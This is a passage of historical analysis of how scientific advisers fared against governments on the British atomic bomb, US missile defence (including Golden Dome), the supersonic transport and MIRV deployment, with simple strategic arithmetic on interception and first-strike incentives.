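This was wrong on military problems. Blackett had trained as a naval officer and fought at the Falklands and Jutland in the First World War. In the Second World War he directed operational research for the Admiralty, using measurement and statistics to work out how convoys, aircraft and weapons performed in practice. He also studied the bombing offensive against Germany and doubted its value at the time. Few people in Britain were better qualified to estimate what a given number of bombs would do.

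The comment is fairer about politics, since Blackett had no special knowledge of Soviet intentions and his political judgement was unsettled. In October 1946, after a visit to the United States, he wrote to Attlee that he had "rather definitely changed my views" about what international control could achieve. When he circulated his new opinions, the physicist Nevill Mott told him that they were "absolutely disastrous". Ministers could reasonably decline to defer to Blackett on a question about which scientists disagreed.

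But Attlee had asked for political advice, since a committee cannot propose an international policy for atomic energy without making political judgements. Officials also tended to object to scientists giving strategic opinions only when they disliked the opinions. Before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, Tizard had advised the Chiefs of Staff that the only answer to such a weapon was to threaten retaliation. That was as much a strategic judgement as anything Blackett wrote, and it matched what Attlee came to believe. If a scientist has left his field, that is a good reason to check his argument against other people's knowledge, but it doesn't show that the argument is mistaken.

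The government continued to use Blackett within the limits Attlee had set. When Attlee dissolved the Advisory Committee in January 1948, Blackett became vice-chairman of the nuclear physics committee, which remained in place.

### Six ministers in January 1947

Blackett's advice had in practice failed by Christmas 1945. On 18 December GEN 75, Attlee's small cabinet committee on atomic energy, authorised a reactor at Windscale in north-west England to make enough plutonium for about fifteen bombs a year. Nobody had yet formally decided to make a bomb, but Churchill had told Parliament in November that he took it as agreed that Britain should make them, and no one contradicted him.

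In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the AEC and the GAC. It also barred the United States from sharing nuclear information with any other country, including Britain, which had helped to invent the bomb. The British called the law the McMahon Act, after the senator who later campaigned for the Super.

On 25 October GEN 75 considered a second plant, to enrich uranium, at a cost of £30–40 million over five years. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the President of the Board of Trade, argued that the recovering economy could not afford it. They were about to win when the Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, arrived late. He said he did not want any later Foreign Secretary to be talked at by an American Secretary of State as he had just been, and that Britain had to have the bomb whatever it cost, with "the bloody Union Jack on top of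 it." These words are not in the minutes, as the historian Peter Hennessy points out in the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. Michael Perrin, an official who was in the room, recalled them on television in 1982. His wording may not be exact after 36 years, but the record confirms that Bevin got his way.

Blackett tried again in the same weeks. In letters in the Royal Society's *Correspondence with Clement Attlee*, he told Cripps and another minister about a friendly interview with Attlee. On 11 November he sent Attlee a new paper on what Britain should do if the United Nations talks on atomic energy broke down. The dates in his files show that the paper became a GEN 75 paper only in February 1947.

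By then a separate group of ministers had made the decision. On 8 January Attlee and five ministers met as GEN 163, a new committee that never met again. They agreed "that research and development work on atomic weapons should be undertaken" in the greatest secrecy. Attlee had left out the spending ministers, Dalton and Cripps, and *What's the Context?* (2022), a British government history blog, calls their absence "no coincidence".

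Attlee overruled Blackett's first paper and took the formal decision before his cabinet committee had considered the second. Blackett's isolation made him easy to ignore, but it probably did not change the result. A unanimous report against the bomb from Anderson's committee would have been harder to put aside than one man's memorandum, and ministers might have asked officials to work out what Britain would do instead. But such a report was never likely, because the committee included the head of the army and the leader of the British team at Los Alamos. Dalton and Cripps also lost, though they had far more power than any adviser.

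Secrecy then kept other experts out of the argument. Parliament learned of the programme in May 1948, when the Minister of Defence mentioned atomic weapons in reply to a question and said it would not be "in the public interest" to say more. Attlee's government hid about £100 million of spending from Parliament so well that Churchill was amazed to discover it when he returned to office in 1951.

### Status, the Americans and the Russians

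The argument that a rival might get the weapon first dominated the American debate over the Super but mattered less in the British decision. Ministers knew and worried that the Soviet Union wanted the bomb. But the United States already had one, so the question was whether Britain could count on American protection. The NATO treaty was still more than two years away. Attlee later explained that he had feared the United States would return to isolation and that he could not take risks with British security in the meantime.

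At the January meeting, Bevin said that Britain could not acquiesce in an American monopoly and that other countries might well develop the weapon. Both points suggest that the McMahon Act, meant to keep the bomb in American hands, gave the British a stronger reason to make their own. If cooperation had continued, Dalton and Cripps would have had a better chance of winning the argument about cost.

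Status is harder to separate from security. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British project, thought that the decision had "emerged" from general assumptions, including an almost instinctive feeling that a great power must have every major new weapon. Michael Quinlan, who had been the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, takes a kinder view in his *Introduction* to the British Academy's collection of cabinet papers. He finds prestige among the motives, "though not in a shallow showy sense", because ministers thought that the bomb would make other countries take Britain seriously. He also notes that they rarely spelled out how it would influence the United States. This is a large gap in the case for the bomb, since its makers expected it to have so much political value.

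Wheeler (1988), in *The Roles Played by the British Chiefs of Staff Committee*, questions whether historians have given strategy too little credit. Attlee had thought about deterrence from the beginning, and the chiefs recommended a British bomb in July 1946. But GEN 75 had authorised the plutonium reactor seven months earlier, so the chiefs' advice can't have started the programme.

### Tizard's warning

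Tizard became chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence in November 1946. Blackett had wanted him on the Advisory Committee from the start, but Attlee had not appointed him. As adviser, Tizard tried to gain some control over nuclear weapons policy but failed, because the bomb project belonged to the Ministry of Supply, and Lord Portal, who ran the project, could go directly to the Prime Minister.

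In 1949 Tizard argued that Britain should stop trying to become an independent nuclear power. He thought it was still a great nation but no longer a great power, and that it would damage itself by continuing to behave like one. Bevin had told the Commons in May 1947 that the government did not accept that Britain had ceased to be a great power. Tizard was therefore disputing the assumption behind the programme and questioning the whole of the government's foreign policy.

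Tizard also faced a practical difficulty that Blackett had not faced in 1945, because Tizard was asking the government to abandon reactors it had already paid to build. The Soviet test of August 1949 made that harder still. Wheeler describes an argument from 1949 to 1951 between Tizard and Portal over defence priorities and the future of the British deterrent. Portal had led the Royal Air Force during the bombing of Germany, when Tizard and Blackett had wanted to give the bombers fewer resources. The programme continued, and the public could not read Tizard's paper for decades. In March 1981 the government was still withholding it because, according to Hansard (1981), officials had not had time to review it.

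### What the bomb cost and what it bought

Britain tested its first atomic bomb off north-west Australia on 3 October 1952. The £100 million in hidden spending was substantial but not ruinous. It came to about a ninth of the $3.75 billion (about £930 million at the exchange rate of the time) that the United States had lent Britain in 1946, the loan that was keeping the country solvent. Dalton, Cripps and Blackett were right that the project competed with recovery, though the evidence doesn't show that the bomb did the economy great harm.

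The expense continued after the first bomb. Four weeks after the British test, the United States exploded Mike, a hydrogen device, and Britain was again a generation behind. In 1954 Churchill's cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb too. The chiefs had wanted 200 atomic bombs by 1957, but in 1956 Britain had 14. A government that wants a weapon for prestige has to keep replacing it as the leading powers advance. Tizard's warning applies better to this long commitment than to the original £100 million.

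Ministers had hoped that the 1952 test would restore American cooperation, but it did not. Having the bomb also did not protect Britain from American pressure during the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States helped force British troops out of Egypt by refusing financial support.

Cooperation resumed in 1958. Congress repealed the relevant parts of the McMahon Act on 30 June, and by August the two countries had an agreement to share information on nuclear weapons. Quinlan credits the British tests in the Pacific, which had shown technical competence. But President Eisenhower had agreed to seek the change on 24 October 1957, two weeks before Britain's first successful megaton test and three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. British progress made the country worth cooperating with, but American alarm about Soviet rockets probably determined the timing.

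Even so, ministers have a good case against Blackett and Tizard here. Without a weapons programme, Britain would have had little to exchange, and the agreement gave it access to American designs that it could not have produced cheaply alone. Securing the agreement took more than eleven years from the decision of January 1947 and required a hydrogen bomb as well as an atomic one. In June 1959 the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, held a secret meeting of officials and military men which concluded that Britain's nuclear force had so far "paid a handsome dividend" in foreign policy. The participants were judging their own policy, and they were unsure that the benefit would continue.

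Blackett's claim about security is harder to test. The Soviet Union did not attack Britain, but it might not have done so in any case, given the American forces in Europe. After Blackett's 1948 book, critics denounced him as an apologist for Stalin and the FBI put him under surveillance (Nye, *Blackett*, 2004). Opinion of him later improved. A reviewer in *The Spectator* (1956) thought that time was proving him right, because he now attributed the peace to each superpower's fear of the other's retaliation. That explanation fits poorly with his earlier advice, because Attlee had wanted a bomb so that an attacker would fear retaliation. However, a balance between Washington and Moscow did not obviously require a third arsenal in London.

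Later events supported the dissenters on independence. Britain cancelled its own long-range missile in 1960 and planned to buy an American one, Skybolt. When the United States abandoned Skybolt in December 1962, Macmillan had to ask President Kennedy for Polaris submarine missiles instead. At a meeting on 31 December, Edward Heath, a senior minister, said the affair had exposed "the extent of our dependence on the United States." The Minister of Defence added that Britain could not afford to develop its own system as insurance.

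## Missile defence and the supersonic airliner, 1967–1975

Once Attlee had rejected their advice, Blackett and Tizard had nobody else to persuade. Twenty years later, American presidents overruled their science advisers on missile defence and a supersonic airliner, but both projects needed money from Congress, and several advisers took their case there. Congress ended the airliner project, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of stopping the missile defence system.

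### Science advisers in the White House

In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower moved the committee that Oliver Buckley had chaired under Truman into the White House, where it became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Its chairman, James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was also Eisenhower's full-time science adviser and could speak to him directly.

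The armed services responded to Sputnik by proposing antiballistic missiles (ABMs), rockets that would destroy enemy warheads in flight. In November 1957 the Army asked for a system costing $6.7 billion. According to *Advice and Dissent*, Eisenhower consulted PSAC and refused because the technology was inadequate. John Kennedy attacked him for this in the 1960 election campaign, but once he became president his own science advisers persuaded him to refuse too, and their view prevailed until 1967.

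### Why the advisers expected missile defence to fail

A long-range missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then releases its warhead, which coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The defender has the most time to act during this coast, but the attacker can also deceive him most easily then. With no air to slow them, light and heavy objects follow the same path, so a balloon shaped like a warhead flies like one. The attacker can also send more objects than the defender has interceptors, or avoid the defence by using bombers or ships. The interceptors of the 1960s carried nuclear warheads, and their explosions could blind the defender's radar.

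The economic objection was that an attacker could overcome a defence for less than the defence cost. In an invented example, one more missile carrying one warhead and nine decoys costs the attacker $20 million. An interceptor costs $5 million, and the defender fires two at every object that might be a warhead. The defender then needs 20 more interceptors, which cost $100 million, five times what the attacker spent. The result depends mostly on whether the defence can recognise decoys. If its radar could pick out the real warhead, the defender would need only two more interceptors, which would cost $10 million, half of what the attacker spent.

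Even without decoys, some warheads in a large attack would probably get through. If two interceptors are fired at each warhead, and each works 80 per cent of the time independently of the other, both will fail 4 per cent of the time. On average, 4 warheads out of 100 would reach their target cities.

These arguments are weaker against a poor rival with few missiles. They are also weaker when the defence protects missile silos, because it can let many warheads through and still succeed if enough missiles survive to retaliate. Supporters of ABMs later relied on both cases.

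### January 1967: "the scientists say No"

By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building anti-ballistic missiles around Moscow, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted a system called Nike-X to protect 25 American cities. Congress had voted $167.9 million to prepare for production, but Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who opposed Nike-X, had not requested the money and did not spend it. On 4 January 1967 he brought all the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors to meet President Johnson.

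The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), minutes written by Johnson's aide Walt Rostow, records General Earle Wheeler's case for Nike-X. Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, conceded that it could not cope with every attack. He said it would still protect much of the population, make Soviet leaders more cautious in a crisis and deny them a first strike.

The scientists disagreed. Killian called anything beyond a limited first step "extremely dangerous". George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's second science adviser, expected a much faster arms race that would end all hope of arms control. Jerome Wiesner, who had advised Kennedy, said he had spent much of his working life on defensive systems and now believed the offence would always overcome them. Herbert York, the physicist who later wrote the history of the hydrogen bomb debate, thought more American lives would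 be at risk once the Soviet Union responded. He wanted vigorous research to continue without deployment.

McNamara agreed with them about the Soviet response. He also said Nike-X would realistically cost $20 billion to build, not the official $13 billion, and $40 billion over ten years.

The meeting also discussed a "thin" system that might stop a few Chinese missiles or an accidental launch. It would cost $4.2 billion, with a likely overrun of 25 to 50 per cent. Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and York opposed it too. Kistiakowsky thought that the pressure to expand it would be irresistible and that China could get around it, for example by exploding a dirty bomb 50 miles offshore. Killian was not persuaded that the country needed it, but called it the most sensible choice if politics required a first step. Donald Hornig, Johnson's own science adviser, leaned towards a slower version if it would help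 negotiations with the Soviet Union. McNamara called the decision "marginal" and warned that the system would be almost impossible to stop once begun.

Johnson first tried to negotiate limits on missile defences, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea in June. On 14 September Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defence an issue in the 1968 election. Four days later McNamara announced the thin system, soon named Sentinel, though he spent most of the speech arguing against a bigger one. People joked at the time that Sentinel was a defence against American Republicans, according to Time's *The ABM*.

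In the speech McNamara named seven scientists who had unanimously opposed a defence against the Soviet Union. *Advice and Dissent* accuses him of hiding that all of them except John Foster, then director of Pentagon research, had also opposed the thin system. The accusation is partly fair, because McNamara did leave out the opposition of Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and York. But Killian and Hornig had been more equivocal than the book says, and Rostow recorded no opinion from Foster or his predecessor, Harold Brown.

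Two of the factual disputes have since been settled. Some intelligence analysts thought a second, larger Soviet network was an ABM system, but it was for shooting down aircraft, as Hornig's staff had believed. China did not deploy a missile that could reach the whole continental United States until the early 1980s, much later than the thin system's supporters had expected.

### Suburbs, senators and Safeguard

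In November 1967 the Army named the first ten areas it would survey for Sentinel bases, and eight were near large cities. The main interceptor had a range of about 400 miles, so the bases did not need to be so close to them. The choice made sense mainly as preparation for the larger system that McNamara had rejected.

*Stopping Sentinel*, another chapter of *Advice and Dissent* (1974), describes what followed. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM who had worked on the Mike test and advised several presidents, set out the technical case against Sentinel in *Scientific American* in March 1968. That autumn physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, told local newspapers where the missiles would go. At a meeting in the suburb of Westchester, all but about 25 of nearly 400 residents voted against the site. One woman said they would rather keep the town dump. Many residents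 cared less about decoys than about having hydrogen bombs nearby.

Nixon, by then President, replaced Sentinel in March 1969 with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment at sites away from cities. Safeguard's main task was now to protect American missile silos from a surprise attack. His administration consulted PSAC three days after he announced the decision. Nearly all its members thought the deployment senseless, and the administration asked them to keep that opinion confidential. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to endorse a very limited deployment.

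A Senate subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee let former advisers argue in public and checked what officials told Congress about whom they had consulted. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as one of the independent scientists he had talked to. Two days later Panofsky testified that they had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and he called the deployment unwise.

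In 1970 Foster told the subcommittee that a committee including opponents of Safeguard had found that the equipment would do the job the Pentagon wanted. Two of the committee's members, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote to Gore that it had not endorsed the deployment. The Pentagon then released the report, which showed that the committee believed engineers could devise a more cost-effective way to defend the silos and had reached no consensus on defending cities against China.

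The opponents made mistakes too. In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America criticised some of their calculations of how many American missiles would survive a Soviet attack.

The closest vote came on 6 August 1969, on Senator Margaret Chase Smith's proposal to stop both research on Safeguard and its deployment while allowing research on other ABM systems. The Senate divided 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* points out that the opponents had already lost when Vice President Spiro Agnew made it 51 to 50, although *Advice and Dissent* credits Safeguard's survival to his vote. Smith's amendment also went further than York, who in 1967 wanted research to continue. A milder amendment that barred only deployment lost 49 to 51, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*. A year later the Senate voted 52 to 47 against removing money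 for additional sites.

### The treaty and the site in North Dakota

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two ABM sites. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site with 100 interceptors. The two countries had accepted conditional limits on their defences, and each could verify the other's compliance largely by satellite.

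People still disagree about whether Safeguard or its opponents deserve the credit for the ABM Treaty. The U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* quotes Kenneth Rush, Packard's successor, who called Safeguard a "catalyst" and said that the Soviet negotiators worried most about American defences. This supports Hornig's suggestion that a limited start might help negotiations. Frank von Hippel, in Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* (2025), writes that public opposition to missiles in the suburbs forced Nixon to negotiate. The two explanations are compatible, because Safeguard gave Nixon something to trade and the opposition in Congress made it unlikely that he could build much more of it.

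The United States built one ABM site, in North Dakota. It became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the next day. Its 100 interceptors could not have coped with the multiple warheads the Soviet Union was by then putting on its missiles. In a 1972 interview, The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy*, Wiesner said he thought public opposition had held ABMs to "a modest waste of money", a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion.

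### Missile defence in 2025 and 2026

The United States left the treaty in 2002 and has since built non-nuclear interceptors that collide with warheads in space. They are meant for small attacks, such as one from North Korea. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines whether they could stop one North Korean missile, or ten launched in quick succession. The report favours the defence by leaving out multiple and manoeuvring warheads, but still concludes that American capabilities are low and will probably remain low for 15 years.

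Even ten missiles are hard to stop. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten warheads, a defence needs about a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. If each interceptor succeeds half the time, independently of the others, the defender needs seven per warhead, or 70 in all. The United States had 44 in 2025. Decoys would raise the number needed and undermine the assumption of independence, since a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all.

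In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much more ambitious system, later called Golden Dome, to protect the country against all kinds of missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. In May he said that it would cost $175 billion and be operational before his term ended, as Science News reported in *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. The Congressional Budget Office has since estimated the cost at $1.2 trillion. The programme's director says that estimate is based on bad data.

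The most ambitious part of the plan is to put interceptors in orbit to strike missiles while their engines are still burning. Most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, quotes the physicists' estimate that stopping a single solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600. He multiplies this by some 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to get 1.2 million, which is too simple because the same interceptors could also cover a distant launch site. But an attacker who launched two missiles together from one place could force the defender to double the number of interceptors, so the old cost-exchange problem has returned in a severe form.

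Lamb and Grego, the study's chair and co-chair, see no prospect of a successful defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack (*Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, 2026). They report that Golden Dome's leaders now intend to start with smaller threats, such as a strike on American leaders or an attack by an emerging missile power. The programme has therefore moved some way towards a thin system.

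In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed a deep cut in Trump's $17 billion request for Golden Dome. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, the Republican-led committee thought that relying on reconciliation, a special budget procedure, threatened the programme's success. This objection was about how to fund Golden Dome and doesn't show that the committee had accepted the physicists' case. Work continues with money already committed, the programme's deputy director told DefenseScoop in *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

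### The supersonic airliner and Garwin's panel

Advocates of an American supersonic transport (SST) argued from the beginning that rivals would otherwise get there first. Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union was developing the Tupolev Tu-144. Najeeb Halaby, head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), warned Kennedy that a successful Concorde would lead to the loss of more than 50,000 American jobs, and that an American president might one day have to fly in a foreign aircraft.

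Kennedy committed the government to an SST in June 1963, although the Stanford Research Institute, which supplied his market estimates, had found no economic justification for one. *The Supersonic Transport*, also a chapter of the 1974 book, reports that he warned of unsolved technical problems, poor economics and public disturbance from sonic booms. He allowed for stopping the project if these proved serious.

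Boeing's supersonic airliner grew from a planned 350,000 pounds to 750,000, which increased its expected sonic boom. In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months. These were weaker than the booms the final design would have made, but more than 15,000 people complained, and 27 per cent of the residents polled did not think they could learn to live with the noise.

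Nixon commissioned two reviews of the SST when he took office in 1969. In one, senior officials doubted that either the SST or Concorde could make money. In the other, a panel of outside experts led by Garwin, then a member of PSAC, recommended that the government cancel the development contracts and withdraw its support. Nixon went ahead with the SST anyway in September, saying that he wanted the United States "to continue to lead the world in air transport".

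Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had signed the GAC's majority annex against the Super twenty years earlier. In March 1969 DuBridge wrote that the government should not subsidise an aircraft with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". By April 1970 he had changed his position. He told a congressman, "I am a soldier." He also said that the President had taken a broader view than his advisers and that he now shared Nixon's faith in American industry.

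### The withheld report and the votes in Congress

The White House kept Garwin's report secret. Two environmentalists, from Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The district court ruled that the science adviser's office was not an "agency" under the act. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971), the appeals court reversed that ruling on 13 April 1971. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether any of the act's exemptions applied. DuBridge's successor, Edward David, released the report on 17 August, after Congress had ended the project.

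The delay mattered less because Garwin had accepted invitations to testify in 1970. He told Congress that whenever Boeing failed to meet the terms of its contract, the FAA replaced them with easier ones. His best-known comparison was that an SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets. The SST's noise level was 17 decibels higher than the standard for jumbo jets, which is a factor of 50 in sound energy. The comparison was correct but easy to misunderstand, since 50 jets together sound only about three times as loud as one.

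Garwin had many allies. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist with no inside information, had been campaigning from his home against sonic booms since 1967. Economists as different as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith opposed the subsidy. Russell Train, chairman of Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, warned that water vapour from a fleet of 500 aircraft could damage the ozone layer. Later work suggested that he had probably overestimated the risk from water vapour and underestimated the risk from nitrogen oxides.

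In 1970 the House approved funds for the supersonic airliner by 176 votes to 172, but in December the Senate rejected them by 52 to 41. Both houses voted in March 1971 to end the programme, and in May the Senate blocked an attempt to revive it. The government had spent nearly a billion dollars. The experts' testimony clearly helped to end the programme, but so did its timing, because the budget was tight and the environment had become an election issue.

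### What happened to Concorde and the Tu-144

After the United States abandoned its supersonic airliner, both rivals continued with theirs, but neither captured the market. This was an unusually direct test of the argument for building a capability before a rival does.

Concorde began passenger service in 1976 and flew until 2003. Pan American, whose options on the aircraft had alarmed Washington in 1963, dropped them in 1973. Only the British and French national airlines ever bought Concorde, and they operated 14 between them, while both sides of the American debate had discussed hundreds of supersonic airliners. The British and French governments never recovered the development costs. The Soviet Tu-144 did worse. One crashed at the Paris air show in 1973, and Aeroflot carried passengers on the aircraft for only about seven months in 1977 and 1978. Boeing's slower 747 dominated long-distance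 travel.

Some of Concorde's trouble came from events that nobody had forecast in 1969, especially the rise in oil prices after 1973. The FAA also banned supersonic airliners from making sonic booms over American land, which closed many routes to Concorde, but the ban would have applied to an American SST as well. Nixon's reviewers had already identified noise and operating cost as Concorde's main weaknesses, so their conclusion was right and their reasoning largely sound.

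This result doesn't transfer easily to weapons. A rival that builds an unprofitable airliner bears most of the loss itself, but a weapon can be a poor investment for the country that builds it and still endanger others.

### The end of PSAC

Nixon abolished PSAC and the White House science office in 1973, soon after his re-election. Von Hippel writes that this was "probably in significant part" because Garwin had publicly opposed the administration on missile defence and the SST. Von Hippel co-wrote *Advice and Dissent*, which urges advisers to speak out, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the consequences of doing so.

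The timing only modestly supports his explanation. Garwin testified in 1970, and his term on the committee had ended by the time Nixon abolished it. The same reorganisation also removed the White House's space council and its emergency planning office, neither of which had embarrassed Nixon over missiles or airliners. Relations between scientists and the White House had also been deteriorating for years. Wiesner recalled in 1972 that Johnson had quarrelled with the scientists over the space programme before becoming President, and the Vietnam War had since divided many academics from the government. Public dissent probably made Nixon more willing to abolish the committee, but there is no good evidence that it would have survived if Garwin had kept quiet.

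*The Advisor's Dilemma*, the 1974 book's chapter on whether advisers should go public, argues that advisers tend to overestimate the future influence they will gain by staying silent, which is the usual reason for discretion. Most of PSAC's members, for example, kept their opinion of Safeguard to themselves in 1969, and four years later they had no committee through which to use whatever influence they had saved.

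Congress re-established the White House science office in 1976. President George H. W. Bush created the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), today's counterpart of PSAC, in 1990. Von Hippel judges that PCAST has never had the influence PSAC had in its early years.

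## Multiple-warhead missiles, 1968–1975

In the 1960s American engineers found a cheap way to launch more warheads than a missile defence could intercept. One missile would carry several warheads and release them one after another towards separate targets. Each warhead is called a multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV). The older multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV) system dropped a cluster of warheads on a single target.

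The Pentagon planned to put MIRVs on about half of its silo-based Minuteman missiles and on a new submarine missile, Poseidon. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) gave cost estimates of $10 billion to $20 billion. Unlike critics of missile defence, critics of MIRVs expected the weapon to work very well and feared the consequences.

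### Why MIRVs favour striking first

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and a warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys about 80 silos. The victim still has about 20 missiles and the attacker has none, so striking first is a bad idea.

If every missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two warheads at each silo by firing only 20 missiles. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, both will fail 4 per cent of the time, so about 96 silos are destroyed. The attacker still has 80 missiles with 800 warheads, and the victim has 4 missiles with 40. The two forces were equal before the attack, so the attacker's advantage comes from firing first. In a crisis, a government that does not want war might fire anyway because it fears that the other side is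 about to.

A real attack would be harder, because the warheads must be very accurate and the first explosion at a silo may destroy the second warhead on its way in. Both countries also had missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not find and destroy in this way, and even 40 surviving warheads could wreck 40 cities. MIRVs made missiles in silos more threatening and more vulnerable, but they did not make a first strike safe.

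Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told a House subcommittee in 1969 that American MIRVs were stabilising. He said they were meant to get through Soviet defences in retaliation and were too small to threaten Soviet silos. But other defence officials had spoken of making Poseidon accurate enough to hit "hard targets", which include silos. According to the subcommittee's report, supporters and opponents of MIRVs agreed that the Soviet Union might end up ahead if both countries fully adopted them, because Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads.

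### Who advised a halt, and what they asked for

The most senior advice came from the General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, which Congress had created in 1961 and which was unrelated to the AEC's committee of the 1940s. Its chairman was John McCloy, a lawyer who had been an assistant secretary of war under Stimson. Nixon could hardly dismiss the group as physicists straying into politics, because its members included Dean Rusk, until recently Secretary of State; Lauris Norstad, a former NATO commander; and the head of the steelworkers' union. Its scientists included Killian and John Archibald Wheeler, who had worked with Teller on the hydrogen bomb.

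McCloy set out the committee's position in a letter to Nixon on 1 December 1970, and Henry Kissinger (1970), the national security adviser, replied. In March the committee had recommended that any arms agreement prohibit the deployment of MIRVs, ban their flight tests and limit missile defences to a low level or zero. In June it had added that inspectors on Soviet soil would do little to increase confidence in a ban. By December the United States was already deploying MIRVs, and the committee proposed a temporary standstill while the two governments negotiated. The Soviet Union would stop its flight tests, and the United States would accept some restriction on its deployment but stay ready to resume it.

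The committee gave four reasons:

- Soviet MIRVs would endanger the whole Minuteman force. The United States would have to spend tens of billions of dollars on replacements, rely only on bombers and submarines, or adopt a hazardous policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack.
- The United States had little need for MIRVs if an agreement kept Soviet missile defences small.
- The money would do more good if spent on conventional forces.
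- The public might see an arms agreement that allowed a manyfold increase in warheads as "cynical and deceptive".

The positions of individual science advisers are harder to establish. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites a PSAC memorandum of June 1969 that proposed a comprehensive freeze on strategic weapons. A year later Garwin, Panofsky, Paul Doty and Jack Ruina compared the options for Kissinger and favoured a ban on missile defences, which is different from a MIRV ban. Kieninger writes that Kissinger's science advisers also thought American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors, but the document he cites for this is one of McCloy's.

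On 9 April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by two Republicans, Edward Brooke and John Sherman Cooper. It asked the President to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union both suspend further deployment of all strategic weapons, offensive and defensive. Kieninger's short quotation from it, about immediately suspending deployment, could suggest that the Senate wanted the United States to stop alone. But in the Congressional Record (1970), the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, stressed the word "mutually", and his party's policy committee described a freeze "with proper verification". Brooke had initially focused on MIRV flight tests, but the final resolution concerned deployment and did not bind Nixon.

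The House subcommittee had already urged the government to give a MIRV freeze high priority in the arms talks, but it rejected giving up MIRVs "regardless of what the Soviets do". All of these groups recommended conditional restraint, so the most influential objections to the GAC majority's position in 1949 did not apply to them.

They also had allies inside the government. Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American negotiators, proposed in June 1969 that both countries "stop where we are". In March 1970 Ronald Spiers (1970) of the State Department wrote in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a MIRV ban and very low levels of missile defence would best serve American security. He added that Nixon did not have to decide on the ban before the next round of talks.

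### Why deployment went ahead

The Pentagon first justified MIRVs as insurance against Soviet missile defence. The interceptors around Moscow carried warheads so powerful that one explosion might destroy a cluster of MRVs, but MIRVs would travel too far apart to be destroyed together. Critics replied that existing American missiles could already overwhelm the Moscow system and that the United States would have time to respond if that system grew. The insurance argument became much weaker in 1972, when the ABM Treaty kept both countries' defences very small, but the deployment of MIRVs continued.

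The armed forces also wanted the extra warheads to cover more targets. In August 1969 General Earle Wheeler (1969), chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in *Proposal for a Moratorium on Certain Strategic Weapons Systems* that the country needed MIRVs to keep up with growing Soviet forces, including some 300 missile launchers then under construction. This is hard to reconcile with Foster's assurance, since aiming at missile launchers is what makes MIRVs look like first-strike weapons.

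Wheeler's case against a halt to testing was stronger. American intelligence could detect full-range MIRV tests of the kind it had seen, but it might miss tests conducted differently. He also recalled that the Soviet Union had ended an informal moratorium on nuclear tests without warning in 1961. That was a good reason to prepare for a sudden Soviet breach, although the United States had detected the 1961 tests at once.

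Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, raised another objection at a meeting on 29 September 1969. When Kissinger asked why the United States did not want a test ban, Packard replied that it would stop the Americans but not the Soviet Union, because Congress would never pay for secret tests. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969) records this exchange at second hand. Packard was right that secrecy was easier for the Soviet Union, but his argument matters only if the Soviets could have hidden enough tests to develop a reliable weapon.

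Another argument was that MIRVs would be a useful bargaining counter. The United States had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054, while the Soviet Union was building them quickly, so American negotiators had few active programmes to trade. Smith thought suspending MIRV tests was the only thing the Soviets might accept as a fair exchange for stopping their construction. Wheeler thought the proper exchange was an American promise not to build more missiles either.

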